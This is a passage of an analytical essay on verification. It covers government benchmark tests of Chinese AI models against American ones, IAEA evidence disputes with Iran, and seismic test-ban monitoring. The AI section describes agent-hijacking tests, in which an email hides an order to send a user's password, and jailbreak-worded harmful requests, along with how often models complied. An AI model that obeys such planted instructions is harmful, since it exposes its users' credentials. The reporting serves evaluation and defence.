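Forecasts about secret events are also hard to score, because scoring requires an agreed answer. Public forecasting sites choose questions whose answers will be reported in the news, such as whether a president leaves office by a certain date. Nobody can score a forecast that a foreign leader has privately decided to build a bomb until the decision comes to light, which may take decades. The questions on public sites also seldom involve someone trying to mislead the forecaster. A model that reads the news well could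 be easy to fool with planted news.

A rival government could check a public record of forecasts for itself, but it cannot check a classified target detector. If an American model had accurately predicted Chinese military exercises on a public site for three years, Chinese officials would know it was good at predicting exercises, but they would still have no particular reason to accept its assessment of a Chinese ship's cargo.

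## American and British government tests of Chinese AI models

Chinese officials can rerun some American tests of Chinese AI, though they cannot rerun a secret American target detector. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test the same models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, runs the US government's tests. Most of its evidence is machine-generated. Software sets the tasks and marks the answers, sometimes with the help of another language model. The results are claims about what a model can do, not about what the Chinese government intends to do with it.

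### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

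The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the American model scored 74% and the DeepSeek model 40%, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI also tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. In a hijacking test, the tester gives the agent an ordinary task and hides a malicious instruction in something it will read. For example, an email might contain an order to send the user's password to a stranger. CAISI had earlier run such tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that includes a bank and a travel service.

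| Headline result | What CAISI measured it on |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek agents 12 times as likely to obey a hijacker | Simulated jobs with hidden malicious instructions |
| DeepSeek answered 94% of requests, American models 8% | Openly malicious requests, worded with a common trick for getting round refusals |
| DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | Answers to politically sensitive questions |
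| An American model cost 35% less | 13 performance benchmarks |

The first two results concern R1-0528, which was DeepSeek's most secure model. A ratio of 12 could mean 6% against 0.5%, or 96% against 8%, and a company choosing a model would want to know which. Ticong gives the rates for one hijacking test as 37% and 4%. The 94% figure covers only harmful requests that use the trick, known as a jailbreak, and does not measure how often the model would answer the same requests asked plainly.

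Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." That fairly described the comparison with GPT-5, but was much less accurate for gpt-oss, the only American model in the test with published weights. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks whose scores CAISI reprinted in December 2025. The comparison with gpt-oss would have mattered more to a company that wanted to run a model on its own computers.

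### The evaluations that followed

CAISI's December report evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model was the best from China at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Three more evaluations followed in 2026, one of them done jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Published | Chinese model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months behind |
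| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 at hacking |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well below the best American models |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) partly contradicts the impression that the 2025 report gave of Chinese models in general. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. It also held out longer than other Chinese open models, though not as long as the American models, against attacks that software had tailored to it. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused when the testers simply gave it the task of building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

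The Kimi K3 test was narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks that involved flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

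Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. One success shows that a model can do a task, but failures are weaker evidence that it cannot. Even a score of 0 out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks, and a different set-up might raise that rate. Kimi K3's success is also limited evidence of what it could do against a real network, because the simulated one had no defenders and the testers had built in a route through it.

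### How a test score becomes a claim about capability

The choice of tasks probably has the largest effect. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) used different benchmarks and found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two models were nearly equal at mathematics, but V4 Pro did much worse than the newest American models on abstract puzzles, hacking and PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

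Models cannot have seen the answers to a private test during training. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test PortBench it scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8. The gap was only 12 points on a public coding benchmark. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on public problems like those in the benchmark. The gaps may also differ because rewriting a whole program, as PortBench requires, takes different skills from fixing a fault in one, as the public benchmark requires.

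Test results also depend on tools and settings. CAISI gave the models a generic program for using tools and limited how much text they could process. It used the Chinese developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce some of their published scores. For mathematics it used a prompt from Z.ai, because GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who didn't know about that prompt would have underestimated the model without making any obvious mistake.

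Even two official tests of the same model can differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the Chrome tasks in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The difference is small and may come from a change in the set-up, but it is larger than the stated margin of error on the first score.

Getting a model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation, can take a lot of work. The Israeli company A Security built a system of four cooperating agents and tried different models in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each test site had only 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 flaws and the runners-up's 86% is 12. The company also tested no Anthropic models. Still, a Chinese model can come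 first when the tasks, the set-up and the American competitors are different.

For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off. This is the right choice for measuring how far American technology has advanced, but it is less useful for estimating the danger from ordinary criminals, who have only the public versions. They might get more help from a weaker Chinese model that never refuses.

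### Turning scores into months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

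The method treats ability as one quantity, which is a convenient simplification. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one mathematics benchmark, 97% to 92%, but lost to it on hacking challenges, 32% to 46%, so its overall score depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and it used only one benchmark each to measure V4 Pro in two of them.

The last step is to find when American models had the same score. V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, and American models had gained about 460 points in the eight months since GPT-5's release, or roughly 57 a month, so the stated error of 28 points on V4 Pro's score equals only about half a month of progress. But DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks gave a lag of two months instead of eight. The stated error covers chance variation within CAISI's tests, but not the much larger effect of choosing different tests.

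CAISI last stated the lag as eight months, but its report on GLM-5.2 implies a shorter one. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a gap of about six months. At hacking, it matched an American model from February 2026, a gap of about four months.

The British institute's estimate is close to this. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, UK AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* says the tests covered cyber tasks, including finding security flaws, analysing encryption and carrying out longer attacks without help. Epoch AI, an American research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in May 2026 that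 open models were four months behind.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |

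These figures can all be right, because they describe different models and different skills. The groups also differ, since Epoch covers open models in general, whereas CAISI compares countries.

Estimates of the lag also differ depending on the date of measurement. Suppose a new Chinese model matches an American one that is four months old, and the next good Chinese model arrives five months later. The lag is four months on the first model's release day and nine months on the day before its successor appears. An analyst could honestly report either number, or the average of six and a half.

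Rankings can change just as quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Epoch estimated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, while Mozilla estimated a gap of three to six months.

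Assessments differ on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. CAISI's May chart showed American models extending their lead, while UK AISI found the gap closing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites a third assessment, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stayed about the same. Different tasks may also explain this disagreement, but confirming that would require testing several years of models on the same tasks. Officials deciding whether export controls are working should not rely on any one of these charts.

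### Objections to the American tests

The Decoder adds that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The suspicion is reasonable, because CAISI describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, and Lutnick used its first report to warn against relying on foreign models. He called them "adversary AI", a phrase that South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) quoted near the top.

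CAISI says it ran the tests because President Trump, in his AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. Its tasks include assessing the models' capabilities, spread and security flaws, and any "malign foreign influence". A government has an ordinary interest in all of these when its citizens are downloading the models. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

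An interest in the outcome does not make a measurement wrong, and several of CAISI's findings were unwelcome to American companies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that CAISI found GPT-5-mini cheaper than DeepSeek's best model that year. But in May 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and in July it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in the world at its release.

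CAISI responds to the concern about selective comparison by saying that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. That would rule out dropping tests on which the Chinese model did well, but outsiders cannot verify the claim. CAISI could remove this doubt by publishing the list before its next test. Even with an early commitment, the original list might not be neutral.

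Mixing security and political findings did more harm to the 2025 report. Engineers in Beijing and Washington would agree on whether an agent had sent a phishing email but not on whether an answer about Taiwan was misleading, so a Chinese reader who rejects the political finding may dismiss the security findings too. Political results can still be useful to a buyer if they are specific. For example, CAISI's December report found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. The July report on GLM-5.2 contains no political test, which should make it easier for Chinese specialists to take seriously.

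The results the centre does not publish could matter more than any flaw in its tests. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July. If the order applied mainly to American models, readers were seeing the faults of Chinese models more often than those of American ones.

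By November, the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be changed or softened, while supporters think closer ties could increase the centre's funding of $10 million a year.

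British participation makes the results somewhat more credible, because a second government has to endorse them, but it is not fully independent corroboration. The joint Kimi K3 assessment used the same Chrome benchmark and scoring method as CAISI's own work, so a flaw in either would affect both governments' conclusions.

No Chinese official or developer seems to have answered the American findings point by point. DeepSeek and Z.ai published their own, more favourable scores. Chinese state media have preferred to cite the percentage gap between the two countries' best models, which *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put at around 3%, the lowest on record. A model can score only a few percent lower and still be months behind, especially on easy tests. On one set of science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.4%, so the Chinese model made about twice as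 many mistakes.

### What published weights allow the other side to check

Z.ai can check CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 by running the same weights on the same tasks, and a university in Brazil could too. To get a comparable result, they also need the prompts, settings and scoring rules, and CAISI released only some of these.

| Part of the GLM-5.2 evaluation | What is public | Can Z.ai repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
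| The Chinese model | Its weights | Yes |
| Mathematics, science and most hacking and coding tasks | Tasks, general settings, text limits, the mathematics prompt | Largely |
| PortBench, hijacking and harmful-request tests | Descriptions and scores | No |
| American models with safeguards switched off | Scores | No |

The last row means Z.ai can check its own model's score but not the whole lag, which also depends on the American models' scores. Z.ai could pay to use the public versions of those models, but their safeguards might block some of the hacking tasks and make the Chinese model look better by comparison.

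CAISI has a good reason to keep some tasks private. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the centre, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test rather than the skill. CAISI also argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each private test when a new one replaces it. Z.ai could then check last year's findings, but officials would already have acted on them.

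Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers also withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and now says it will report such findings through state databases.

Repeating a test also provides no information about models that outsiders don't have. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the version Z.ai offers online might behave differently, especially in security tests. A Chinese developer may have a stronger model that it has not released, so comparing only released models could overstate China's lag. American companies also have unreleased models.

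Military versions are even harder to assess. An army can download an open model, train it further on its own intelligence reports and connect it to its own sensors, and none of this would show in the public weights. Refusal scores mean little here because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Its report has one annex on Zhipu (Z.ai's former name) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified. Z.ai can dispute an American mathematics score by rerunning the benchmark, but it has no comparable way to show that the Chinese military is not using its model.

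## The atomic energy agency's data analysis and Iran's objections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether governments use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Unlike the American testers of Chinese AI models, it can send inspectors into a state's facilities to weigh and sample the material. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors found that Iran had not complied with its obligations.

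Some commentators then claimed, almost certainly wrongly, that the accusation had come from software made by Palantir, the American company behind the Maven Smart System. Iran's own complaint is harder to dismiss. Much of the evidence came from Israel, and Iran said it had never seen some of it.

### How the agency judges a state

A state under full IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they count, weigh and measure. The basic test is arithmetic:

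missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 150 should hold 550. If inspectors measure 548, two kilograms are unaccounted for. If the scales and samples are accurate to within three kilograms, measurement error could explain that gap, but not a gap of 20.

Accounting of this kind cannot reveal a building that nobody declared. To look for signs of one, inspectors wipe walls and floors with cloths, which laboratories then check for microscopic particles of uranium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a particle with a clearly different share shows that someone has processed the material. The agency also studies satellite photographs, scientific publications and other open sources, and information from other governments.

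The IAEA said it had used "all safeguards-relevant information" for its 2025 assessment, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. In *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*, Massimo Aparo, writing as head of the agency's safeguards department, said that one group of divisions carries out inspections, another provides technical analysis, and the staff evaluate the results together.

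### What MOSAIC does

MOSAIC was a project to rebuild the safeguards department's computer systems between 2015 and 2018. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*, by agency officials Abazi and Coyne (2018), describes a move away from a 20-year-old mainframe. According to the IAEA (2018), the project cost €41 million, employed 150 in-house specialists and produced more than 20 applications.

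Staff use most of these applications for office work, such as planning inspections, writing them up and searching old records that they once had to fetch from a filing room. States can submit declarations through an encrypted portal, which Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA announces web-based system for safeguards declarations* describes as part of the project.

Software could most easily affect a judgement through the collection of open sources. The agency used to gather tens of thousands of items a year, and by 2018 it was gathering 140 million, or about 380,000 a day. That is far more than its staff could read, so software has to help decide what they see. As with satellite imagery, there is a risk that omissions go unnoticed.

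The agency's announcement did not mention Palantir, but two months earlier Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) had reported that a modified version of the company's predictive-policing software was at the "analytical core" of MOSAIC. Citing agency documents, the article said the tool mapped ties between people, places and nuclear material. It could process some 400 million "digital objects", including social media feeds and satellite photographs, and it helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections. The agency had carried out 60 of these in Iran since 2016. An agency spokesman would say only that the data-mining programme ran in a secure environment and within the existing legal framework.

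Andreas Persbo, who ran the verification group Vertic in London, told Bloomberg that a false assumption entered without a proper qualification would produce a false result, and that people would end up convincing themselves it was real.

The two accounts are consistent if Palantir supplied one important tool within a much larger system. The agency's whole MOSAIC project, including its filing system, cost about €41 million, or roughly $50 million at the exchange rate of the time. Later commentary often wrongly gives that figure as the price of an artificial intelligence called "Palantir's Mosaic".

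### The May report and the June vote

In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of nuclear material that Iran might have hidden. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, delivered it on 31 May 2025. It covered four sites, where most of the activities dated from before 2004. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) review its findings site by site in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. They wanted the Board to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, so their commentary is more severe than the agency's wording. An earlier IAEA report (2025) records where inspectors had found uranium.

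| Place | What the agency concluded | Man-made uranium particles |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | In 2003 Iran made neutron sources there, devices that can start the chain reaction in a bomb | Not sought, because Iran had levelled the site |
| Marivan | Iran tested explosives there in 2003, including four full-scale hemispherical implosion systems | Found in 2020 |
| Varamin | Iran ran an undeclared pilot plant for converting uranium until 2003 | Found in 2020 |
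| Turquzabad | Iran stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018 | Found in 2019 |

The IAEA's Board adopted a resolution on 12 June complaining that Iran had cleaned up locations and repeatedly failed to give technically credible explanations for the particles (IAEA, 2025). The Board ruled that these failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance.

The finding concerned old activities and Iran's continuing refusal to explain them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found in the May report clear evidence of past violations but no evidence of a current illicit programme. Grossi called Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60% a serious concern, since a bomb needs about 90%. But his report did not support the conclusion that Iran was then building one.

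### Iran's objections

Iran replied on 3 June with a long note, which the IAEA circulated to all its members as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Some of Iran's objections are much stronger than others.

Iran argued that the Board had closed the subject in December 2015. The Board did end its consideration of the item then, but inspectors found the particles in 2019 and 2020, and closing the item did not resolve how they got there. Iran also pointed out that it received 493 of the 682 inspections in its group of 32 states in 2024. This is good evidence that Iran cooperated at declared facilities, but the dispute was about undeclared ones.

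Iran said somebody had planted the uranium found at Varamin and Turquzabad as sabotage. If one saboteur contaminated both places, the two findings would share a cause and be much weaker evidence than they appear. But the agency also said that particles from Turquzabad had the same signature as particles from an Iranian laboratory, so the saboteur would have needed matching uranium. A hostile intelligence service with agents in Iran might have obtained it, though ordinary storage of Iranian equipment is a much simpler explanation. Iran said it had no recordings of the alleged sabotage because it installed cameras at Turquzabad only after the media had mentioned the place.

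Iran's objections to particular pieces of evidence were stronger. It objected that the agency had used a single poor-quality satellite image to conclude that containers had gone from Varamin to Turquzabad. It also said that the agency had never raised the neutron sources or certain uranium cylinders with Iran before publishing. The agency says it gave Iran detailed information with its first requests for explanations. Both accounts could be true, because the agency may have shared the basis for its early questions but not for its later conclusions.

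Iran objected most to the source of the evidence. It called the documents and photographs forgeries from Israel, a state that had sabotaged its facilities and assassinated its scientists. The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, agreed that Israel was a source, writing that much of the report was based on evidence from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. On the blog Soldier of the Pen (2025), a former member of the agency's safeguards staff rejected Iran's charge that the department had become political but thought some of Iran's points "ring true".

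### Did Palantir's software produce the accusation?

A Ron Paul Institute commentary, citing the online outlet DD Geopolitics, says that the basis for the June resolution "reportedly" came from the agency's software and not from Mossad or another Western service. A similar Brownstone Institute piece says that the algorithm infers "hostile intent" from indirect signs such as metadata. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025), written for readers who follow the UN, is more careful and says that Palantir "apparently" played a role.

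These articles add little to one another. The ScheerPost version (2025) relies on Bloomberg's article for Palantir's role, and the others repeat Bloomberg's figures of $50 million and 400 million objects. Bloomberg's reporting is good evidence that the agency had the software in 2018, but it cannot show what the agency did with it seven years later.

The dates in the most specific version of the claim also don't fit. According to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026), MOSAIC flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June 2025, which reportedly formed the basis of Israel's intelligence. Grossi had finished his report by 31 May, so a surge in June cannot have led to it.

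There is little sign of a surge either. The agency's quarterly reports put the stock of 60% uranium at 274.8 kilograms on 8 February, 408.6 on 17 May and 440.9 on 13 June. The stock grew by about 1.4 kilograms a day until mid-May and 1.2 a day after that. These averages could hide a brief jump in the growth rate, but not a very large one.

The findings themselves are a better test, because software could have contributed much more to some than to others.

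| Finding | Main evidence | What software could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at three undeclared places | Swabs and laboratory analysis | A suggestion of where to look |
| Uranium unaccounted for at a declared laboratory | Accounts and measurements | Comparison of the records |
| Movement of containers at Turquzabad | Satellite images | A search for changes between images |
| Neutron sources and explosive tests in 2003 | Largely documents and photographs | Links between names, dates and places |
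| Failure to cooperate | Iran's letters, answers and refusals | Storage and retrieval |

Palantir's tool may well have helped the agency decide which places to visit. Bloomberg expected the agency to use it on the 55,000 files and 183 CDs that Israel said its agents had stolen in Tehran. But if the software had picked an innocent warehouse, the inspectors would probably have gone there and found no uranium, because the choice of site does not affect what the swabs pick up there.

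The account of the neutron sources is more vulnerable to analytical error because the agency could not take samples at Lavisan-Shian. A program that wrongly linked two people or two dates could have misled the agency's analysts. No public document shows that this happened, and Iran blamed Israeli forgeries rather than an algorithm.

The Brownstone Institute piece also mentions documents that Iran leaked on 12 June and claimed showed Grossi sharing MOSAIC's results with Israel. If genuine, the documents would be evidence of a serious breach of confidentiality, but they would not show that software had produced the findings.

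Grossi answered the claim at a UN press conference in October 2025. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of the event, quotes him as rejecting the idea that the agency blindly followed "some mysterious AI platform". He said that AI helped to filter and order information, while inspectors drew the conclusions. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the agency's older documents and the nature of the evidence support him. The National (2025) reports that he also told reporters "no one can believe" an agency report would trigger military action. This is less convincing because, even if Israel had planned its attack long before, the Board's vote gave it a useful justification.

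### Evidence that comes from an enemy

An accused state can dispute a measurement in fairly well-understood ways, such as asking a second laboratory to analyse another swab from the same wall or asking inspectors to weigh a container again. The state may still lose the argument, but both sides know what is in dispute.

A pattern in data is much harder to dispute. Suppose a program links an Iranian engineer to a weapons programme because he travelled with two of its members and ordered unusual steel. To dispute the link, Iran would need the travel records, the order, the rule that connected them and the number of innocent engineers who fit the same rule. Iran faces a similar problem with a stolen document it can't examine. It can say little except that the document is a forgery, which it would also say if the document were real.

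The agency has good reasons to keep some of its evidence secret. If it disclosed an intercepted letter, the government that supplied it might lose its source and would then be slower to help again. The assessed state could also learn which sites to clear of evidence. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency already had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained its confidential documents, including questions that inspectors were planning to ask. So the agency cannot open its files to every member in the way that the organisation that monitors nuclear tests shares its raw data.

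This argument is weaker for the files from Tehran. Israel's prime minister announced the theft on television in 2018, so showing Iran a page would not reveal the archive's existence. It might reveal which pages the agency found useful, but that information is less sensitive.

The agency can check such material itself. In 2003 it examined letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic. For its November 2011 report on Iran, it assessed its own information together with information from more than ten states, and judged it credible as a whole because the technical details, people and dates were consistent.

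Consistency is persuasive only if the sources are independent, because a competent forger would also make names and dates match. A site visit is a stronger check. The agency had details of a secret plant at Varamin and of contaminated equipment that Iran had sorted and removed from it. Inspectors who went there found man-made uranium.

Even that does not authenticate every page. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding uranium at a site named in a genuine document, but a 5% chance at a site a forger picked at random. Finding uranium then multiplies the odds that the document is genuine by 18. But if the forger knew of a real contaminated site and added an invented weapons test to the description, the chance would be 90% in both cases, and the visit would give the agency no evidence about the test. The evidence that Iran handled undeclared uranium is therefore stronger than the evidence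 for each weapons experiment.

The agency could narrow this gap by letting a few outside specialists, acceptable to both Iran and the supplying government, examine the disputed papers in Vienna. Iran might still reject the result, but other governments on the Board would have a better basis for judgment than the competing claims of Israel and Iran.

### After the inspectors left

The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. These dates come from a Persian text of the agency's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

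Talks with the United States did not restore access. In June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials were accusing Iran of misrepresenting what it had agreed to. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant that month, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

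Without inspectors, the agency depends more on the kinds of evidence Iran can least easily check. In October 2025 Grossi said that satellites showed no sign of faster enrichment but did show renewed movement at nuclear sites, according to PBS's *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (2025). A year later he reported signs of movement at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex the agency has never inspected. In an interview relayed by Jornal do Comércio's *AIEA perde visibilidade sobre programa nuclear do Irã e não vê inspeções* (2026), he said he had no concrete information about what was happening there. Satellite images can show a lorry at a tunnel entrance, but they can't be used to measure the uranium inside.

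The agency does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is. Iran announced the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the attack began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the well-known figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, not a current inventory.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This is not evidence that Iran did so. Iran denies it, and inspectors with access to the stock could test much of that denial by weighing the material. After two wars, the result might still be ambiguous. If inspectors recovered 400 of the 441 kilograms, the rest could be under rubble at a bombed plant or in an undeclared tunnel.

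## Shared automatic monitoring for nuclear tests

Iran complained that it had never seen some of the IAEA's evidence. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests is much more open because it sends the same recordings to every member state. China can therefore examine the faint signal that American officials attributed in February 2026 to a secret Chinese test.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring network anyway, whereas the American and Russian centre for sharing missile-launch data never opened.

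### Four kinds of station

The network will have 337 facilities when it is complete, and 307 have been certified so far (CTBTO, 2026). Sixteen of the 337 are laboratories, and the rest are stations of four kinds.

| Kind | Planned stations | What they pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
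| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

Dozens of states host the monitoring stations, among them the United States, Russia and China. A government that wants to hide a test must therefore evade instruments in its neighbours' territory as well as its own. The station at the centre of the Chinese case is at Makanchi, in eastern Kazakhstan.

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can show that something exploded or that the ground moved, but only radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear. A well-sealed underground test may release almost no radioactive gas, and the wind may carry what does escape away from the nearest station.

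### From a vibration to a reviewed bulletin

The ground is never completely still, so the software must first pick out signals from the background. The seismologist Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the software divides the average strength of the vibrations in a short, recent window by the average over a longer one. If the threshold is 3, for example, the software records a detection when the short average reaches three times the long one.

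Many stations are arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. Combining their recordings strengthens a signal relative to background noise by a factor of up to the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of 16 can be four times as sensitive as a single instrument. An array can also estimate the direction a wave came from, because the wave reaches some sensors slightly before others.

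In the second step, software groups detections from different stations into events. It tries many possible locations and starting times, and keeps those whose predicted wave arrivals match detections at several stations. A single array can give only a rough location, based on the direction of the waves and the delay between the faster and slower ones. For an event 720 kilometres away, a 5-degree error in direction moves the estimated location by about 63 kilometres.

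The data centre in Vienna then sends out three automatic lists of events. The first comes out within a couple of hours, and the third, which uses more data, after about half a day. Analysts correct the third list by removing false events, adding missed ones and adjusting locations. They publish the result, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, some days later. An event normally needs detections at three or more of the network's main seismic stations to be included.

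About 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin come from the third automatic list, according to Kitov. Analysts find the rest in other ways, including by searching the recordings from scratch. The share varies a good deal. In *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (2026), which covers a period of many earthquakes off eastern Russia, it seems to have been 71% on a day with 117 reviewed events and 100% on a day with nine.

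The 60% is a kind of recall and does not measure the software's precision. A government that wanted to react to an automatic list within hours would need to know how many automatic events the analysts throw out, but there seems to be no recent public figure for this.

The analysts also miss events. Kitov estimates that the bulletin for the area around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, is complete only down to about magnitude 4. He has worked on a more sensitive method that compares new data with the recording of a known past event. Two events a few kilometres apart send their waves through nearly the same rock, so their recordings look alike even when one event is much weaker. In trials, analysts at the data centre checked the candidate events this method found and accepted enough to increase the number of events in the bulletin by 50% to 70%.

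### NET-VISA

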